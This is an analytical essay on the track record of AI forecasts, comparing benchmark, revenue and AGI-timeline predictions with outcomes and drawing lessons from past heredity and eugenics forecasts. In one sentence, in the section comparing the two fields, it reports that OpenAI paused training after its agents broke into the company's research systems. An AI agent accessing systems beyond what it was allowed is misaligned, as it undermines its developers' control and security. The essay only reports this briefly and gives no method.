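Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, reviewed more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He compared several groups' expectations with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

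Todd included his own forecasts. He predicted on a panel in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025, giving a timing ratio below 0.3, and 94% by September 2026. He had not expected it to reach 97% until 2030.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace did not last. He also failed to appreciate how low scores grow. If a score of 2% doubles at each step, it reaches 32% after four steps, while someone who expects it to rise by two points each time will predict only 10%. (The doubling has to slow down as the score approaches 100%.)

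Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of that year. Most had heard of the survey through X or an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
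|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

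On FrontierMath, these forecasters were almost exactly right a year ahead, whereas Todd's later forecast was much too low. They were more accurate than a forecast of no change on every line except the last, public concern, which they greatly overestimated.

### Company leaders and public promises

Todd thinks that people would have done quite well by assuming that what company leaders predicted within six months would take 6 to 18 months, a timing ratio between 1 and 3. A ratio of 3 is as bad as that of Simon's forecast about all human work, but here it means a delay of only a year.

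The leaders' record looks much worse when forecasts are scored as simply right or wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent public predictions by September, and only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence can't give a reliable success rate. The ledger's results are still compatible with Todd's verdict, because he counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a near miss, while the ledger counts it as a failure.

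The fourth failure was computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Software now reads some kinds of scan very well, but hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton was partly right about what the technology could do but wrong about how it would affect the profession, much as Arthur C. Clarke was with remote surgery.

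The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recalled that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In a contest about a year later, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points a question, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. That lead was well within the range of chance, whereas in spring 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI, so a strict scorer would wait to judge the two forecasts, but Cowen's already looks far better than Silver's.

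### How researchers' dates have moved

AI Impacts, a research project, has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2059 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a date of 2047, 12 years earlier, from a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

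A different survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), questioned some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019. Their combined date for the final goal had moved from 2062 to 2076, based on only 49 matched responses. Yet researchers in 2019 expected many specific milestones sooner than those in 2016 had.

The dates also depend on the wording of the question. AI Impacts also asked in 2023 when every *occupation* could be fully automated, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answer as 2116. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply by 2047, it is hard to see what would delay full automation for another 69 years. At least one of these answers must be badly wrong, and neither deserves much weight as an exact date.

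Researchers' forecasts of nearer milestones are easier to check, and some were much too cautious. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026. GPT-4 could do so by 2023, a ratio of actual to forecast time of 0.7. In December 2024, according to Todd, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is a Millennium Prize problem, giving a ratio of about 0.06. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

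### Scoring the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might take over its own development within about two years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but thought the change would more likely than not come later.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) graded the first predictions of a scenario that both had helped write. It found that measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, or a timing ratio of 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.65). For example, they had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the forecast. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, which they considered a worse guide.

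By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, or a timing ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. The three were assessing their own predictions, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet that anyone could check.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their views much more. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

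That lead is much less certain than the benchmark results. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's share would be less than half of what Lifland and colleagues assumed.

The forecasters have also changed their own dates considerably. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracked forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April, then to November 2027 by August.

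*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows the same kind of movement among other forecasters. They mostly brought their predicted dates for AGI forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Such shifts are reasonable if the evidence changed as much as the dates did. But someone who consulted these forecasters in 2025 would have been given a noticeably later date than a year before or after.

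### Money, jobs and everyday use

Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue about as often as they have underestimated the technology. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

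Use of AI at work has also grown slightly faster than expected. Most forecasters on Todd's panel thought workers would use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that it has not had them. There are early signs of a change in surveys by S&P Global, which asked firms whether adopting AI had increased or reduced their number of employees. In an earlier survey, roughly equal shares of firms reported increases and reductions, but in the latest one the share reporting reductions was five percentage points larger. These are shares of firms, so they do not show how many jobs were lost.

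Some capabilities have improved far more quickly than these economic figures. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents match or beat a professional's work on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

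A rough calculation shows why such gains might not yet be visible in national statistics. If all tasks take equally long, workers use AI for 5.7% of them, and AI cuts the time for each of those by three-quarters, the total saving is 0.057 × 0.75, or about 4% of working time. Even this estimate is generous. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which only 26% of Americans who used AI at work said that it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

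The way scientists use AI may also help explain the delay. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academics had sent to ChatGPT. AI could already solve open problems in mathematics, but reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's requests. Scientists followed up on about a third of the answers, for example to ask for corrections. They had all enrolled in a special plan for researchers, so other scientists probably use AI less.

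Public opinion has changed slowly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of people in an international survey who thought AI products did more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who said AI made them nervous also rose two points, to 52%.

### Forecasts that are not yet due

The AI forecasts scored here mostly cover one to three years and are about benchmarks or revenue. Most forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, are for dates that have not yet arrived. Many of them are about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

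| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI scored, 2025 | The same | Half expected it by 2030 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median date 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median date 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
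| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The panel's dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it did, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%.

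Experts in the same survey forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The people who forecast the recent past most accurately do not agree about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all had moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years, but that none was especially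 reliable.

The tournament's next questions fall due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the AI experts gave it 9%.

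## Applying the lessons to forecasts of transformative AI

A reader could use the heredity record to argue for distrusting AI forecasts. The argument has four steps:

1. Experts on heredity made large errors about dates, causes and public acceptance.
2. They made them because of their situation. Results took decades to arrive, nobody knew how genes worked, and many forecasters had a cause to promote.
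3. People who forecast transformative AI are in much the same situation.
4. Transformative AI will therefore probably come later, and change less, than they expect.

### Why the heredity forecasts failed

The experts certainly made errors, but the famous errors may not be typical. This problem came up in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, a 2013 online discussion in which participants looked for historical cases that might help people plan for AI. One participant suggested "eugenics people". Another remembered an old biology book whose author thought eugenics a waste of time, because a real effect would need intervention on a far larger scale than anyone imagined. So some experts got it right, but nobody knows what share. The first step holds only in a weaker form: trained scientists such as Davenport, Fisher and Cattell made serious errors, some of which their contemporaries pointed out.

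It is harder to show that their situation caused the errors. Fisher and Haldane worked in the same country with the same science, yet Haldane saw the harms of sterilisation much more clearly. Muehlhauser lists this difficulty among the obstacles to learning from old forecasts, since very few studies can show which factors made a forecaster accurate.

Some errors can be found from a forecast's reasoning alone. Cattell assumed in effect that changing conditions would add nothing to test scores. Fisher calculated his 17.4% figure using a single gene frequency for what were really hundreds of conditions. Anyone can look for similar steps in an AI forecast. The effect of motives is much harder to trace. For example, nobody can find out what Fisher would have written without Leonard Darwin's £100 a year.

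### How the two fields compare

| | Heredity, 1890 to 1940 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | About 30 years for a human generation | Months for a benchmark, years for effects on society |
| Experiments | Possible on flies and maize, but not on human breeding | Possible on the AI systems themselves, but not on a whole economy |
| Who pays and who adopts | Often the state, acting on people who had little choice | Mostly companies and users who expect to benefit |
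| Whether forecasters build the thing forecast | Seldom | Often |
| Understanding of the mechanism | Nobody knew what genes were made of | Developers know how they train a model, but only partly how it produces its answers |
| View of ability | Often a single inherited quantity | Often a single level of general intelligence |

The biggest difference is that AI forecasters can get feedback sooner. While Epoch AI's respondents were forecasting scores for 2025, OpenAI's o3 model raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, so some of them could adjust their forecasts almost at once. Cattell waited 13 years to repeat his survey. But practice at short-term forecasts may not help much with long-term ones. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the contest that first identified superforecasters, looked only one to six months ahead, and Muehlhauser thinks little can be learned from them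 about forecasts for ten years or more.

AI developers can also run experiments that geneticists could not. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. Safety sets some limits on this work. In July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the company's research systems.

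Eugenicists mostly asked people to make sacrifices for the sake of the population, whereas companies buy AI because they expect to gain. AI should therefore spread more easily than Muller's plan did. The historian Bess (2020) adds in *Plan B for Strong AI* that arms races will make it hard for anyone to hold back, and that history gives little reason to count on restraint. His argument is a stronger reason to expect that somebody will build very powerful AI than to expect that people will use it widely. Workers who lose their jobs and residents near data centres bear burdens they did not choose, and they can vote and protest.

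Many AI forecasters work for companies that build the technology. They know about unpublished results and can direct money towards meeting the dates they forecast. They also have strong reasons to sound confident. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attributes the field's bold predictions partly to vague core ideas and partly to opportunism. Forecasting about heredity was somewhat similar, since Laughlin drafted the model law whose success he later forecast.

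A forecaster can do well without understanding the mechanism in detail, as the Illinois maize breeders did. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), giving models longer to think, and building better software around them. So far they have, although his forecasts of the resulting scores were much too low.

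AI forecasters are only partly in the geneticists' position. Someone forecasting next year's benchmark results has advantages that Haldane and Cattell lacked, but few of those advantages help with forecasting AI's effect on employment in 2040.

### One quantity or many

Cattell treated intelligence as something a nation could have more or less of, and many forecasts of AGI rest on a similar idea, which has a direct historical link to his. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) traces the modern notion of intelligence, which emphasizes differences between individuals, to Galton. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI models on ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew partly out of Cattell's later work. On this scale, where 100% matches a well-educated adult, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

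GPT-5's scores were very uneven, with full marks on two abilities and zero on one, the storage of long-term memories. Its total of 57% is a plain average of ten scores. A geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would be 0% because one score is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) varies the type of average in this way, on the view that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. A forecast that AI will reach a certain "AGI score" is therefore incomplete without the formula for that score.

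*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tests whether AI ability behaves like one quantity. It calculates how much of the variation between AI models' scores on four benchmarks a single combined score can capture. The combined score captured 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, after developers began training models to reason at length.

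The drop fits the idea that models have become more specialised, but the evidence is weak, because with only four models even unrelated random scores would give about 60%. The 92% is also hard to interpret. Godfrey Thomson, who wrote the Scottish intelligence test, argued in 1916 that people's scores on different tests could rise together without any single underlying ability, as long as the tests drew on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Krakauer notes that AI models learn from much the same text and that newer ones tend to be better at everything, both of which would make scores rise together.

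Forecasters often infer one ability from another. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) warns that an AI is much more likely than a person to excel at an IQ test but fail at real tasks, and researchers have built systems specifically to solve IQ problems. A forecaster who expects an AI with high mathematics scores to do good research needs evidence about its research ability.

### Direct comparisons with eugenics

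The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the best-known comparison between AI and eugenics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They believe racism, class prejudice and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in that movement. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, whose supporters want to enhance human beings through technology.

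Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label lumps together people who disagree. Someone can worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance humans. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, since anyone who believed that AI might wipe out humanity within 30 years would make that risk a priority, whatever their philosophy.

Gebru and Torres make a claim about values, which has little bearing on when AI systems will arrive. If a forecaster shares some of Galton's ambitions, that does not make an AI system less likely to arrive in 2028. Their comparison with eugenics is more useful for judging forecasts that AI will be beneficial. Eugenicists predicted gains for "the race" and gave little weight to the people they wanted to sterilise. Anyone who predicts that AI will benefit humanity should also say who is likely to lose by it.

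### Whether to discount every forecast

People who think every AI forecast should be pushed back can cite speech recognition. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many others in the field thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and kept saying so for decades. Bill Gates predicted that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, then 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. After the forecasts of the 1990s, the industry needed nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

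They can also cite Sam Altman, who told an interviewer in August 2026 that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines," according to TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026). He blamed the economy's inertia, because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. About 49% of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, which is quick for a new technology but apparently slower than he had expected.

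Todd's forecast is strong evidence against a general discount. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average, yet AI reached 53% a year before his deadline. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy". A discount would have increased most forecasters' errors. For example, superforecasters estimated that AI would take 13 years to reach gold-medal level at the Olympiad. Doubling that estimate would have moved their date from 2035 to 2048, and AI reached that level in 2025.

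The two sides are mostly looking at different things. Recent forecasts underestimated how fast test scores and revenue would rise, while Altman overestimated how fast habits would change. The heredity record also gives more reason to doubt forecasts of social change than forecasts of what is technically possible. Speech recognition fits this pattern poorly, since the technology itself was late. But in the 1990s the method that eventually worked did not yet exist, and Haldane likewise had no working method for replacing the placenta. A forecaster who extends a trend already under way is in a better position.

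Shifting every forecast later or earlier would be a mistake. Todd had corrected his own habits by the end of 2025, and he reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, so anyone who now adjusts them for slowness may overshoot. Widening the range is usually safer. If someone in 2026 forecasts an event for 2030, applying timing ratios from 0.5 to 3 to the four-year wait gives a range from 2028 to 2038.

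### A procedure for judging one forecast

1. **Restate it so that somebody could score it.** Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and asks whether a machine that was good at IQ tests and nothing else would count. The same problem affects AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the verdict on whether AGI exists depends on the definition chosen.
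2. **Split it into capability, timing, uptake and consequence.** Give each part its own probability.
3. **Identify the mechanism.** Ask whether anyone has shown it working in the case being forecast, or only in an easier one.
4. **Ask what the forecaster is holding constant.** An AI forecaster might leave out regulation, a shortage of chips or a serious accident.
5. **Check the forecaster's stake.** A financial interest does not make a forecast wrong, but it is a good reason to find out who decides whether the forecast has come true.
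6. **Set early tests.** Write down what should have happened by the halfway point if the forecast is on course.

### An automated AI researcher by March 2028

In October 2025 OpenAI announced goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Sam Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal." The dates are partly a plan, but The Information described them as a very specific prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so it is fair to score them as forecasts.

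The announcement leaves "true automated AI researcher" open to interpretation. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, and OpenAI describes one that works under human supervision to advance AI research. A strict version of the forecast is that by 31 March 2028 an OpenAI system will choose its own questions, complete most projects without human correction, and produce improvements that OpenAI uses in a major model. A lenient version would allow people to correct the system during most projects.

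OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the intern goal, which gives a timing ratio of just under 1. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged that it had reached the goal from its own measurements, some of which are less impressive than the announcement. To its credit, it published the finding that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

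The evidence for the 2028 goal is weaker. By August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human research, but this measures how long they ran, not how much they achieved. High-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. This may be partly because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves and because a plan takes fewer words than a program. Still, choosing what to study is what would distinguish an automated researcher from an intern.

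OpenAI acknowledges that the mechanism also has a weak point. Research is a series of steps, and a failure at any of them can hold up the whole process. If agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the process takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so research runs about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

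OpenAI's date depends on the company being allowed to continue and choosing to do so. The company says it will slow down or stop if it cannot make its systems safe. Its experience this summer suggests that limited restrictions would not delay it much. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible hacking abilities, and the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. A general ban on training would be very different, and if one came into force, a scorer should record that the forecast's condition had failed rather than count it as a miss.

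### Putting numbers on the forecast

OpenAI has not said when an automated researcher would transform society, but readers care about the forecast largely because such a researcher might do so. The table adds two links to the chain. Each probability is illustrative and conditional on the links above it holding.

| Link | What has to happen | Illustrative probability | Chance of getting this far |
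|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Current methods can produce an automated researcher | 90% | 90% |
| Timing | OpenAI has one by March 2028 | 50% | 45% |
| Uptake | Businesses use the resulting AI for half of their work by 2034 | 50% | 23% |
| Consequence | World output grows by at least 10% in some year before 2036 | 50% | 11% |

World output now grows by about 3% a year, so annual growth of 10% would be a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Someone could think it quite likely that an AI system that could cause this growth is possible, and still give only an 11% chance that the whole forecast comes true.

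The 50% chance for timing may be too high. Todd's rule for company leaders, that developments take one to three times as long as they predict, would put the automated researcher between March 2028 and January 2033. He based the rule on predictions for the next six months, so extending it to 29 months is a guess. A reader who trusted the rule might lower the chance of meeting the deadline to 20%, which would reduce the final figure to 4.5%.

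Uptake is at least as uncertain. At 20% the final figure is again 4.5%, and at 80% it is 18%. A reader who thinks the two equally likely should use their average of 50%, which gives 11% as before. Being unsure about uptake lowers the final figure only if the reader also has reason to think that average is too high.

The answer changes more if the links depend on each other. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and capability stays at 90% in both cases.

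| | Timing | Uptake | Consequence | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast world | 80% | 70% | 70% | 35% |
| Slow world | 20% | 30% | 30% | 1.6% |

The two results average 18%, although timing, uptake and consequence each still average 50%. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure when the links tend to succeed together, as with the advances needed for ectogenesis.

Success at one stage can also make the next less likely. Very capable systems might frighten the public and lead governments to restrict them. If uptake is 30% in the fast world and 70% in the slow one, the overall chance falls to about 9%. Something similar happened to the eugenicists, whose most ambitious plans aroused the strongest opposition. A forecaster should therefore ask whether success at one stage would help or hinder the next before multiplying the probabilities.

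The chain also leaves out other routes. OpenAI might succeed a year late, or another company might succeed first. If there is a 10% chance of such growth even if a step in the chain fails, the total probability is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.10, or about 20%.

Early tests can improve these estimates well before 2028. A reasonable test for March 2027 would require that people step in during fewer than a quarter of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and that an outside evaluator confirm this. Suppose OpenAI has an 80% chance of passing if it is going to meet its deadline and a 30% chance if it is not. A pass would then raise the chance of an automated researcher by March 2028 from 45% to 69%, and a failure would lower it to 19%.
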